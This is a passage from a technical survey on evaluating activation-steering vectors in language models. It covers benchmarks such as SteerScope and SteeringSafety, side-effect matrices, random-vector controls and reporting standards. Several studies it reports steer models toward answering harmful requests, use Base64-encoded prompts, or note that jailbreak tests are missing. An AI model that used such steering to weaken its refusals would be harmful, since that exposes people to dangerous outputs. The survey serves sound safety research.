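A vector that made the model copy any suitable name from the passage would produce this pattern. Copying gives the right answer in the first column and the wrong one in the third, and without a passage there is nothing to copy. A rise caused by indiscriminate copying would not reflect the intended concept, which is faithfulness to relevant information.

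An answer counts as wrong whenever it fails to match the original, so the score does not show whether the steered model copied the misleading name, said that the passage did not answer the question, or guessed. Counting the answers that gave the name in the irrelevant passage would show how often it copied.

### Whether control survives changed prompts

Robust specificity concerns a related behaviour under prompt shift, while *FaithSteer-BENCH* tests how the intended behaviour holds up. It sets one strength for each method on separate calibration data and keeps it for every test, since someone who deploys a steered model will not retune it for each new prompt.

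Each question about the steered behaviour offers an answer that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. The main measure is the average probability the model gives to the target answer. A method has to pass three gates:

- **Control:** the average probability is at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above that of the unsteered model, accuracy rises by at least 0.05, and the results do not vary too much.
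- **Utility:** accuracy on general benchmarks falls by no more than two percentage points.
- **Robustness:** the average probability under the worst of the changed prompts is at least 80% of its value under the original prompts.

The published summary covers refusal questions in four models, each tested with both a difference-of-means method and Inference-Time Intervention. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate. Four passed the utility gate, all using difference-of-means vectors, and one passed the robustness gate.

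The failures at the control gate are partly due to its strictness. The difference-of-means vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average probability from 0.65 to 0.77, but this improvement of 0.12 was smaller than the required 0.15.

One robustness test rewrites each question in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. With encoded questions, the average probability was between 0.46 and 0.51 for both methods, in all four models and on both refusal and hallucination questions. Guessing between two options would give 0.50. The designers describe the encoding as preserving the meaning of the question, but models of this size may be unable to decode it. If so, they would score near 0.50 whatever effect steering had. Asking the unsteered models encoded questions with obvious answers would show whether they can read Base64.

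Weak steering can also pass the robustness gate. The only combination that passed was the difference-of-means vector in Gemma-7B, whose average probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48 under the encoding. It passed because it kept 83% of its original score, although 0.48 is no better than guessing. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same method fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed because it kept only 66%. Any method that starts at 0.625 or lower would pass with a score of 0.50, so the gate is easiest to pass for methods that had little control before the encoding.

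Other changes to the prompt had mixed effects. A preamble telling the model it was taking part in an independent evaluation lowered the difference-of-means score on hallucination questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.78 to 0.67. On refusal questions in Llama-2-13B-Chat, a similar preamble raised the score from 0.75 to 0.86. The preamble might encourage refusal by itself, in which case steering would not have caused the rise. Comparing the steered and unsteered models under the same changed prompt would separate the two effects, and would also prevent weak methods from passing with chance-level scores.

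### Side effects across safety behaviours

The tests so far examine behaviours close to the intended one, but side effects can also appear in behaviours that seem unrelated to it. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards answering harmful requests, and away from hallucination and social bias. Two of the methods remove a direction from the activations, and the other three add a vector. The study measured the effects on 17 datasets in seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgment.

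They summarise the side effects in one number, called entanglement. If *y* is the score on a dataset without steering and *y′* is the score with it,

entanglement = √(mean of (y′ − y)² over the datasets outside the steered area)

If four scores change by +6, −6, 0 and 0 points, their average change is zero but the entanglement is √(72/4), or about 4.2. Squaring stops opposite changes from cancelling out, but it also counts an improvement as much as a loss, so an edit with high entanglement is imprecise but not necessarily harmful.

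Social behaviour and moral and political judgment changed most, whichever area the team steered. The highest average entanglement for any one area exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models, while the average for reasoning stayed below 2%. Some individual effects were much larger than these averages, and the worst loss in social behaviour reached 76%. The usual checks for side effects test knowledge and mathematics, so they mainly measure the kind of ability that steering disturbed least.

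Some of the effects are hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Using one of the removal methods to steer Llama and Qwen toward answering harmful requests also made them less likely to distort a user's opinion when rephrasing it.

Two vectors can also have similar target scores and opposite side effects. In Llama, two of the methods improved accuracy by about 50% on a test for invented facts. One also made the model less likely to contradict a text it had been given, while the other made this more likely.

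Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, a measure of side effects. A method with little effect can therefore score well if its side effects are even smaller. One method had ratios above 7 for bias in Gemma and Qwen, although its effect on bias was low. A negative ratio means that steering made the target behaviour worse, because entanglement can't be negative. The team describes such cases as causing more entanglement than improvement, which understates the failure.

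By default, the team discarded settings that changed the output too much on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Another precaution, conditional steering, applies the edit only to prompts that resemble the ones the edit is meant for. For harmful requests, it was as effective as unfiltered steering and had much less entanglement. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions the team used to set the trigger. Even with conditional steering, an edit against hallucination made Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

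### The cross-effect matrix

Benchmarks such as *SteeringSafety* steer a few behaviours and test many. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steers and tests the same 67 behaviours, which range from conciseness and empathy to caution about harmful requests. The results form a cross-effect matrix, in which each entry is the effect that steering the row's behaviour has on the column's behaviour. The models tested were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

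To fill in one row of the matrix, the team built a difference-of-means vector for one behaviour and steered the model at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four replies per prompt at each strength. An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt and each measured behaviour, the team fitted a straight line to the ratings. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the strength range to get the total effect. If the average rating for caution rises in even steps from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.4 at the highest, the effect on caution is 0.4. A full matrix took about 128,000 replies per model.

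The team limited the steering strengths to a range where every sampled reply passed a check for broken text. The check allowed perplexity to rise by no more than 20% and rejected text that was too repetitive. The side effects in the matrix therefore occur in readable text, and a fluency score would not reveal them.

The team tested 3,432 side effects in Gemma-3-4B. At the usual 5% significance level, about 170 would pass by chance even if steering had no side effects. To limit this, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the effects that pass. They built the matrix twice from separate halves of the prompts, and the rank correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. In a small control experiment, random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

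Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were significant, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, the largest effect came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised the rating for initiative by 1.09 points.

Side effects were often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs.

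A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. It runs from terse answers to longer, more elaborate ones with more initiative, explanation and examples. Many vectors with different names therefore partly do the same thing. For example, a vector for initiative could raise the initiative rating mostly by making answers more elaborate. The team accepted a vector if it reliably moved the rating for its own behaviour, so its test would not rule this out. Comparing that effect with the vector's other effects in the same row would help. If a vector for initiative changes the depth of explanation more than it changes initiative, its name is probably wrong.

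The pattern could also come from the judge, if it rates fuller answers higher on everything. Ong and colleagues report two results against this explanation. Response length explained at most 19% of the side effects, and on unsteered text the leading pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variation. The second comparison may be uneven, because each matrix entry averages over many replies, which removes noise that would otherwise make a shared pattern look weaker.

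The judge's individual ratings also need more checking. A second LLM judge agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93). For 15 behaviours, an author who had not seen the judge's scores corrected ratings drafted by a language model. The correlations between these corrected ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and exceeded the target of 0.70 for only four behaviours. The matrix is therefore better evidence that side effects are common than that any single entry is accurate.

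### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring every side effect takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for ways to predict side effects without steering the model. A common predictor is the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects. Ong and colleagues found that even the best version of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Low similarity to the refusal vector did not guarantee that an edit would leave refusal unchanged.

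Cosine similarity can't predict asymmetric effects, because it is the same in both directions. Ong and colleagues therefore represent each behaviour in two ways: by its steering vector *v* when they steer it, and by a linear probe *r* when they measure it. A matrix *W*, fitted to ordinary text, estimates how a change at the steered layer will look at the later layer where the probe reads. The predicted effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B is

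(W v_A) · r_B

Suppose for simplicity that *W* changes nothing, and let v_A = (1, 0), r_A = (1, −1), v_B = (0, 1) and r_B = (1, 1). Steering with either vector raises its own behaviour by 1. Steering A also raises B by 1, but steering B lowers A by 1. Neither side effect can be predicted from the cosine between v_A and v_B, which is 0.

To test the forecasts, the team predicted the side effects of behaviours they had left out, using only the 37 to 46 measured behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Given the measurement noise, a perfect forecast would have reached about 0.8 to 0.9, so the method misses much of the pattern.

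The forecasts were better at predicting the direction of effects than their size. Among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Size was better predicted by a simpler rule based on the fact that some behaviours change a lot whatever the researcher steers, but that rule requires an already measured matrix.

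In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, and measured each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistent a feature's effect on the logits is across contexts. Collateral spread is the number of later features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. If steering one feature changes 40 later features and has a logit effect of 2, its spread is 20. Dividing by the logit effect keeps a feature from seeming to have few side effects just because steering it does very little.

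Duan then predicted both measures from properties that researchers can compute without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to other features' directions and which tokens the feature directly promotes. These were better than predictions based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. They worked well in three of the models and less well in Gemma-2-2B.

Duan also used the predictions to select features, and tested the selection on new text. In GPT-2-small, the selected features were more stable and had less collateral spread. In Pythia they were reliably better only on stability, and in Llama only on collateral spread. In Gemma they were partially better, and only on collateral spread. The most useful predictor differed between models, so a rule learned from one model may not work in another.

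Ong and colleagues predict which behaviours will change in the text and in which direction, while Duan predicts how cleanly a feature will steer. A low spread doesn't show which behaviours are safe, and a change in a later feature can leave the text unaffected. Neither approach replaces a test under prompt shift. The 96 prompts behind the cross-effect matrix include borderline-harmful requests but don't test jailbreaks, so a vector that weakened safety only under jailbreaks could appear harmless in the matrix.

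### Steering a robot arm

In robot control, researchers can measure the intended concept directly and see side effects immediately. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered a version of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They tested the height and speed of the arm's movement on the LIBERO benchmark of manipulation tasks.

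Earlier work had steered such models by holding the activations of selected neurons at a constant value. In one example from Babu and colleagues, the robot has to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Without steering, the arm moved too low to place the mug properly. With this fixed steering, it moved higher, as intended, but hit the top of the microwave. Across the benchmark, strong fixed steering cut the success rate from about 71% without steering to as little as 1.8%.

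The intervention did change the concept, but it also had an unwanted side effect. The height score was accurate because the arm did move higher, but it contained no information about the mug.

Fixed steering keeps pushing after the arm has reached the desired height. Babu and colleagues replaced the constant with a feedback controller that adjusts the strength at every step. The controller calculates the error *e*, the desired height minus the current one, and sets

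α = K_P × (current error) + K_I × (sum of errors so far) + K_D × (change in error since the last step)

where the three K values are constants. With only the first term and K_P = 0.5, an arm 10 centimetres below its target gets a strength of 5, and one 2 centimetres below gets a strength of 1. The second term corrects an error that persists, and the third reduces overshooting. Speed needs feedback even more than height does. The model chooses each movement from the current image alone, whereas speed depends on what happens over several steps.

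This controller kept task success close to the unsteered level. The team also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both following the steering target and completing the task. Its success rate was 73.88% when steering height and 76.12% when steering speed, slightly above the unsteered rate.

The comparison with 1.8% overstates the benefit of feedback, because that figure comes from strong fixed steering, whereas the team capped the first controller's strength after finding that stronger edits harmed the task. A fairer comparison would use the fixed strength that produces the same average height or speed. The second controller's training also rewarded task success directly, an advantage fixed steering lacked, so part of its gain could come from learning to do the tasks better, whether or not the arm moved at the desired height or speed.

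## Reporting target, fluency, distribution shift and collateral effects together

A higher target score can have several causes other than a change in the intended concept. Reporting it together with fluency, distribution shift and collateral effects helps because each of the four measures rules out a different false explanation, and none rules out all of them.

| Measure | False explanation it excludes | What it misses |
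|---|---|---|
| Target score, compared with unsteered output on the same prompts | The model would have scored as well without steering | Which of the vector's effects raised the score |
| Fluency | Broken text earned the points | Fluent text that names the concept without expressing it |
| Distribution shift, compared with random vectors | Any disturbance of that size would have raised the score | Whether the direction stands for the concept or for something else, such as an answer label |
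| Collateral effects | A broader change raised the score, such as refusing less of everything | Changes in behaviour that nobody tested |

A steering vector of zeros gets perfect results for fluency, distribution shift and collateral effects, so good results on those three don't show that steering worked unless the target score is reported too. The target score is also weak evidence on its own. For example, if a vector makes a model agree with whatever the user writes, the text would be fluent and a judge of warmth might rate it highly. Only a test of whether the model still corrects a user's mistakes would reveal the problem.

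All four numbers must also come from the same operating point. A paper that reports the concept score at α = 4 and the MMLU score at α = 1 describes two different edits, and a user cannot get both results at once.

### SteerScope's comparison of 23 methods

Yang and colleagues combined many of these measurements in SteerScope, an evaluation suite with 15 metrics. They used it to evaluate 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

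Of the 15 metrics, one is AxBench's concept rating and eleven measure side effects: fluency, relevance to the request, following precise instructions, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The last three measure how much of the effect remains when the prompt language changes, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on the choice of examples. None of the metrics measures distribution shift, since changing the prompt language is a prompt shift.

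To combine the side effects, the team subtracts the steered score from the unsteered score on each of the eleven metrics, reversing the sign where a lower score is better. They divide each loss by the metric's range and average the results with equal weights. A composite of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

The strongest activation method was A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers all layers with a separate strength for each token. At its best overall setting, it raised the concept rating by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. On 50 concepts with English prompts, it raised AxBench's overall score (the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency) by 0.95 on the smaller model and 1.18 on the larger one, while prompting raised it by 0.84 and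 1.03.

When the wider set of side effects is included, however, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. This held on both models and at every tested strength. Some users might still prefer A-PSR, which expressed the concept more strongly, and accept its larger side effect. Users can also turn a steering vector up or down, whereas the comparison included only one setting for prompting.

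A-PSR's lead on the overall score also depended on the amount of training data. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, it gained 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger one, less than prompting's 0.79 and 1.06.

Some weak edits had a beneficial collateral effect, raising MMLU accuracy on Gemma-2-2B. Reversing the vector's direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain came from the particular direction. A researcher who checks only for losses would miss such gains.

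### The same concept gain with more damage

The language test shows that a stable target score can hide growing damage. Yang and colleagues chose steering strengths on English prompts, then repeated the test at the same strengths in their four other languages. The table gives the results for difference-of-means vectors. Each number is the change from the unsteered model in the same language, on a scale from 0 to 2.

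| | 2B, English | 2B, other languages | 9B, English | 9B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept rating | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Loss of relevance | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gain in overall score | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

On the smaller model, the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled and less than half of the overall gain remained, although judged by the concept rating alone, the vector would seem to work equally well in all five languages. The larger model kept 88% of its overall gain.

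Many other methods followed the same pattern. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough on the smaller model to compare, 11 lost more relevance and nine lost more fluency in the other languages. FLAS, which uses an auxiliary network to compute the edit, differed in its concept gain, which fell from 1.06 to 0.47.

The judge may be less reliable outside English. Yang and colleagues cite its agreement with human ratings, which comes from AxBench's check of 30 outputs. Comparing each language with its own unsteered baseline removes any constant difference in how the judge rates languages, but it doesn't correct for the judge if it is worse at recognising damaged Korean than damaged English.

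The study is also limited to two models from the same family. For all single-layer methods, the team steered layer 20 in both models. That layer is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% through the larger one, so differences between the two could come from steering depth as well as model size. The resource-intensive benchmarks, including mathematics and the safety tests, covered only 50 of the 500 concepts.

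### A compact report for one vector

A useful report can be much smaller. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* examines whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. The researchers built a difference-of-means vector from cases where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct followed the passage and cases where it answered from memory. They steered the model on 137 questions it could answer correctly without a passage.

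| α | Followed the passage | KL divergence, concept vector | KL divergence, random vectors of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 56.9% | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 58.4% | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 56.2% | 0.303 | 0.181 |

On target score alone, the best choice would be α = 30. But the team had adopted a KL divergence limit of 0.1, taken from earlier work on refusal, and the largest tested strength that stayed below it was α = 20. They compared both settings with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, the model followed the passage on 75.9% of the same questions. Steering achieved 35% of DPO's gain at α = 20 and 40% at α = 30, so staying within the limit reduced the gain only slightly.

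At the same length, the concept vector changed the output probabilities 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as random vectors did, so comparing them this way doesn't control for the size of the disturbance. In the table, random vectors at α = 30 caused more divergence than the concept vector at α = 20, but the model followed the passage on 45.3% of questions with the random vectors and 56.9% with the concept vector. General disturbance is therefore a poor explanation of the gain.

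The average shows only the net effect of steering, so it can't distinguish an edit that makes some questions worse from one that doesn't. At α = 20, steering made the model follow the passage on 14 more questions and stop following it on none. At α = 25, it gained 16 questions and lost two, which is the same net gain of 14.

To measure collateral effects, the team tested the model on 1,000 MMLU questions and 1,000 ARC science questions. At α = 20, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on MMLU and from 75.4% to 75.2% on ARC. The MMLU drop is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. But treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval that also includes a loss of more than six points. Comparing the runs question by question would narrow that interval. The model's ability to answer the original questions from memory hardly changed up to α = 25, then fell slightly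 at higher strengths.

A prompt designed to make the model follow the passage scored 55.5%, only two questions fewer than steering at α = 20. Without that baseline, a reader could wrongly conclude that the vector is unusually effective at producing this behaviour.

The researchers also subtracted the vector from their DPO-trained model. The model then followed the passage on 42.5% of questions, compared with 70.1% under random vectors. Part of this drop came from the increase in indecisive answers mentioned earlier, which made up 41% of answers, compared with 27% under random vectors. If the remaining answers all came from memory, their share rose from about 3% to 16%. About half of the drop would then be a switch to memory, which is the vector's intended effect, and the other half would be a loss of decisiveness.

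A score that ignores unclear answers can hide such a loss. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 follow the passage, 10 follow its memory and 20 are unclear. After steering, the numbers are 50, 8 and 42. The share that follows the passage falls by 20 percentage points among all answers, but only from 87.5% to 86.2% among clear ones. In the actual study, fixing the set of questions before steering and counting all of them changed one estimated effect from 4.0 to 16.2 percentage points.

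The side-effect report includes no fluency rating, and the KL divergence at a single position can't show whether a longer answer stays coherent. The target score is crude because it only checks which answer's words appear in the text. One researcher labelled 100 outputs by hand, mostly cases where this check disagreed with an LLM judge, and agreed with the judge on 78% and with the word check on 53%. This weakness matters most for steered outputs, which often mentioned an answer without committing to it.

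### Making the random-vector control fair

Some random vectors move the target score. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a single random direction lowered the target score by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The vector under test had much larger effects in the intended directions, so its result stands. If that vector had been weaker, comparing it with only this random direction could have produced a false success or hidden a real one.

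A control can also disturb the model too little. At its best overall strength, SteerScope's control, built from randomly grouped examples, reduced fluency on Gemma-2-2B by 0.004 points, compared with 0.26 for the real difference-of-means vector. The control therefore can't show what a disturbance as large as the real vector's would do.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) address this by scaling every vector until it causes about the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. They steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users. The concept vector changed the logit difference between two permitted answers by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions, which they compared with the results from three sets of 320 control vectors.

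| Control | Effect exceeded by 5% of the vectors | Vectors with a larger effect than the concept vector | Vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random directions among the eight along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Concept vector rebuilt after reversing random pairs of examples | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The last control starts from the same pairs of examples as the concept vector, but a coin toss decides which member of each pair counts as showing the concept. This doesn't fully remove the concept. As with the shuffled labels in the contradiction experiment, a small difference remains, and scaling it up can largely restore the original vector or its opposite. Many of the rebuilt vectors pointed close to the concept vector, and all four with a larger effect had a cosine above 0.80 with it.

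Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for this overlap. If d_i is the difference for pair *i* and *u* is the direction of the average difference, scaled to length 1, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

A = root-mean-square of (d_i·u) / root-mean-square of ‖d_i‖

The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For the Qwen vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58.

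Failing to beat such a control is weak evidence against a vector, because some of the controls are nearly the same vector. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines alongside the comparison. Random directions are almost perpendicular to the concept vector, so beating them doesn't rule out a nearby direction that stands for something else.

An average effect can also hide questions that got worse. On at least seven of the 128 questions, the answer moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. The concept vector also did not beat any of the controls on a test of its weakest effects, though Luo and colleagues say they did not establish how sensitive that test is. On a separate set of questions, the change in the logit difference carried over in only one model, and an improvement in accuracy carried over in none.

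### Choosing a strength within a limit

Researchers can use side effects to decide how far to steer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, limited losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common-sense reasoning) to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A steering strength passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval stayed within the limit on every benchmark. Raj chose the passing strength that changed the target behaviour most, then tested it, unchanged, on new questions.

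The experiment steered seven behaviours up and down in four models with seven or eight billion parameters, for 56 combinations. If no useful strength met the limit, the rule set the strength to zero.

| Permitted loss | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Target effect held on new questions | Both target effect and benchmarks held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 40 |
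| 5 points | 56 | Not stated separately | 43 |

The average target effect barely changed, from 0.125 on the questions used for selection to 0.124 on new ones. If only the target had been tested on new questions, nearly all the edits at the 1-point limit would have looked successful, although most failed the benchmark check. Researchers therefore need to test side effects on new questions too.

Noise probably explains some of those failures. Suppose steering changes the answers to 5% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is about one point below zero. The edit could therefore fail a 1-point limit without doing any harm, a problem Raj acknowledges. Using a strict limit requires a large test set to narrow the interval.

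Protecting three benchmarks did not prevent damage elsewhere. At the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Even so, an average loss that large is hard to reconcile with a claim that the edits preserve general ability.

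### A minimum report

A researcher who publishes one steering vector does not need all of SteerScope. The following would exclude the most common false explanations:

1. A definition of the concept, written before the experiment, that states what output counts as success and which similar concept the vector might represent instead.
2. The target score, fluency, distribution shift and main collateral effects at every strength tested, including zero.
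3. Unsteered output for the same prompts, with the number of prompts that improved and the number that got worse. If the prompts change, the unsteered model should also receive the changed prompts.
4. Two baselines: at least 19 random vectors that cause the same KL divergence as the concept vector, and a prompt with the same aim.
5. A strength chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another, for side effects as well as for the target.
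6. A test designed for the most likely shortcut.

With 19 random vectors, a concept vector no better than a random one would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest among the 20. With only four random vectors, that chance would be 1 in 5.

The sixth item requires the most thought, because the right test depends on how the score could rise without the concept.

| Suspected shortcut | Test |
|---|---|
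| Pushing every answer towards one label | Cross-Rule Transfer and a plain logit bias |
| Using the concept's vocabulary | Human ratings of the outputs at the selected strength |
| Avoiding the question | The share of unclear or uninformative answers, out of all prompts |
| Copying from any passage | A passage that is irrelevant to the question |
| Refusing less of everything | Harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks |

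For the first row, Yuan and Vlachos also recommend plotting how often the model gives each label before and after steering. This takes almost no extra work, since the answers already exist, and the plot makes it easy to spot a vector that forces one label.

### Whether one composite score is enough

Combining metrics into a single score makes methods easier to rank, but the ranking depends on the weight given to each metric. Yang and colleagues tested this by drawing a million random sets of weights for their eleven side-effect metrics. For each set, they checked whether any other method had both a higher concept rating and a smaller composite side effect than prompting.

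| How the weights were drawn | Sets in which nothing beat prompting on both, 2B | The same, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| All sets equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mostly on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend on equal weights. It is less secure for someone who cares about only one or two side effects, since another method beat prompting under roughly one in ten of the uneven weightings. Reweighting also can't correct for effects that the suite doesn't measure.

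Averaging can make serious damage look small. On the smaller model, the difference-of-means vector's fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58 when the prompts changed language. If the other metrics stayed constant, that increase would add only 0.014 to an eleven-metric composite. Gains can also cancel losses. If a vector worsens four abilities by 0.10 each and improves four safety or bias metrics by 0.10 each, the composite is zero.

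Those improvements may not be real. A model that writes gibberish answers no harmful requests and refuses no harmless ones, and if it picks answers at random, it may show little consistent bias. Four of the eleven metrics could then improve because the model is broken. A complete breakdown would show up in the other metrics, but with milder damage, the false gains could offset part of the loss. A researcher who tunes a method to lower the composite would have an incentive, intended or not, to exploit these false gains.

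Raj's rule avoids the cancellation by applying the limit to the worst benchmark result instead of the average. SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, goes further and keeps its eight metrics separate because, according to Shi and colleagues, combining them with weights would have hidden the trade-offs between them.

Adding a metric to a report helps only if someone has checked that it measures what it is supposed to. Shi and colleagues describe a check of one SAEBench metric on artificial data with known features. A dictionary that returned the exact values of a quarter of those features scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

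### Cost and purpose

Broad evaluation requires many model replies and judge ratings. For one method at 14 strengths, SteerScope needs 70,000 replies and 210,000 judge ratings per model just to rate concept, relevance and fluency. Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix needed nearly twice as many replies per model.

The minimum report is much cheaper. Suppose a researcher tries eight strengths on 50 prompts, which takes 400 replies. They then use 100 new prompts at the chosen strength to compare the concept vector, 19 random vectors, an equivalent prompt and the unsteered model, which takes another 2,200. Scoring all 2,600 replies for concept, relevance and fluency takes 7,800 ratings. Multiple-choice benchmarks and a test for the suspected shortcut are extra, but many of these require only answer probabilities. A researcher with less money could use fewer prompts and report wider confidence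 intervals, which would be better than omitting a baseline.

What a report needs also depends on its purpose. In the context-grounding study, steering was mainly a test of whether fine-tuning relies on a direction that already existed in the model. That claim requires evidence that the concept vector has a larger effect than equally disruptive random vectors, and that the model switches answers rather than just becoming incoherent. The share of unclear answers is therefore central to the causal claim, even though it looks like a side effect. It doesn't matter much for this claim that a prompt works about as well or that MMLU falls by two points.

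Someone who wants to deploy the vector, rather than use it to study the model, needs to know whether it works better than a prompt, whether it still works on new kinds of requests, and how it affects safety. A vector can be good evidence about a model's internal workings at a strength that would make it useless in a product, so a paper should state whether its claim is about the model's internal workings or about practical use, and report the evidence for that claim in full.

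### When all four measures look good

A vector can satisfy all four measures and still represent the wrong concept. Raj's results for hallucination are close to an example of this. Across the seven behaviours, the vectors changed multiple-choice answers as intended on new questions and did far better than random vectors with the same KL divergence. They raised perplexity only modestly and mostly stayed within the 3-point limit on the protected benchmarks. For hallucination, the effect also carried over to TruthfulQA's two-option questions in seven of eight cases.

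Raj then asked the models to write free-form answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, and an LLM judge rated each answer from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

The sycophancy vectors worked in both directions, but the refusal vectors could only reduce refusal. Steering against hallucination raised the hallucination rating about as much as steering towards it did. This may be because the vectors shift a preference between two written options without changing how often a model invents facts when it writes its own answer. The judge's ratings may also be wrong, since Raj did not check them against human ratings, and 24 prompts is a small sample.

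More multiple-choice questions, benchmarks and random vectors would probably have given the same favourable results, because the weakness was the format of the target score. The free-text test was informative because it could distinguish the intended concept from the suspected shortcut. A vector that reduces hallucination should reduce invented facts in any format, but one that only changes how the model chooses between options might not.
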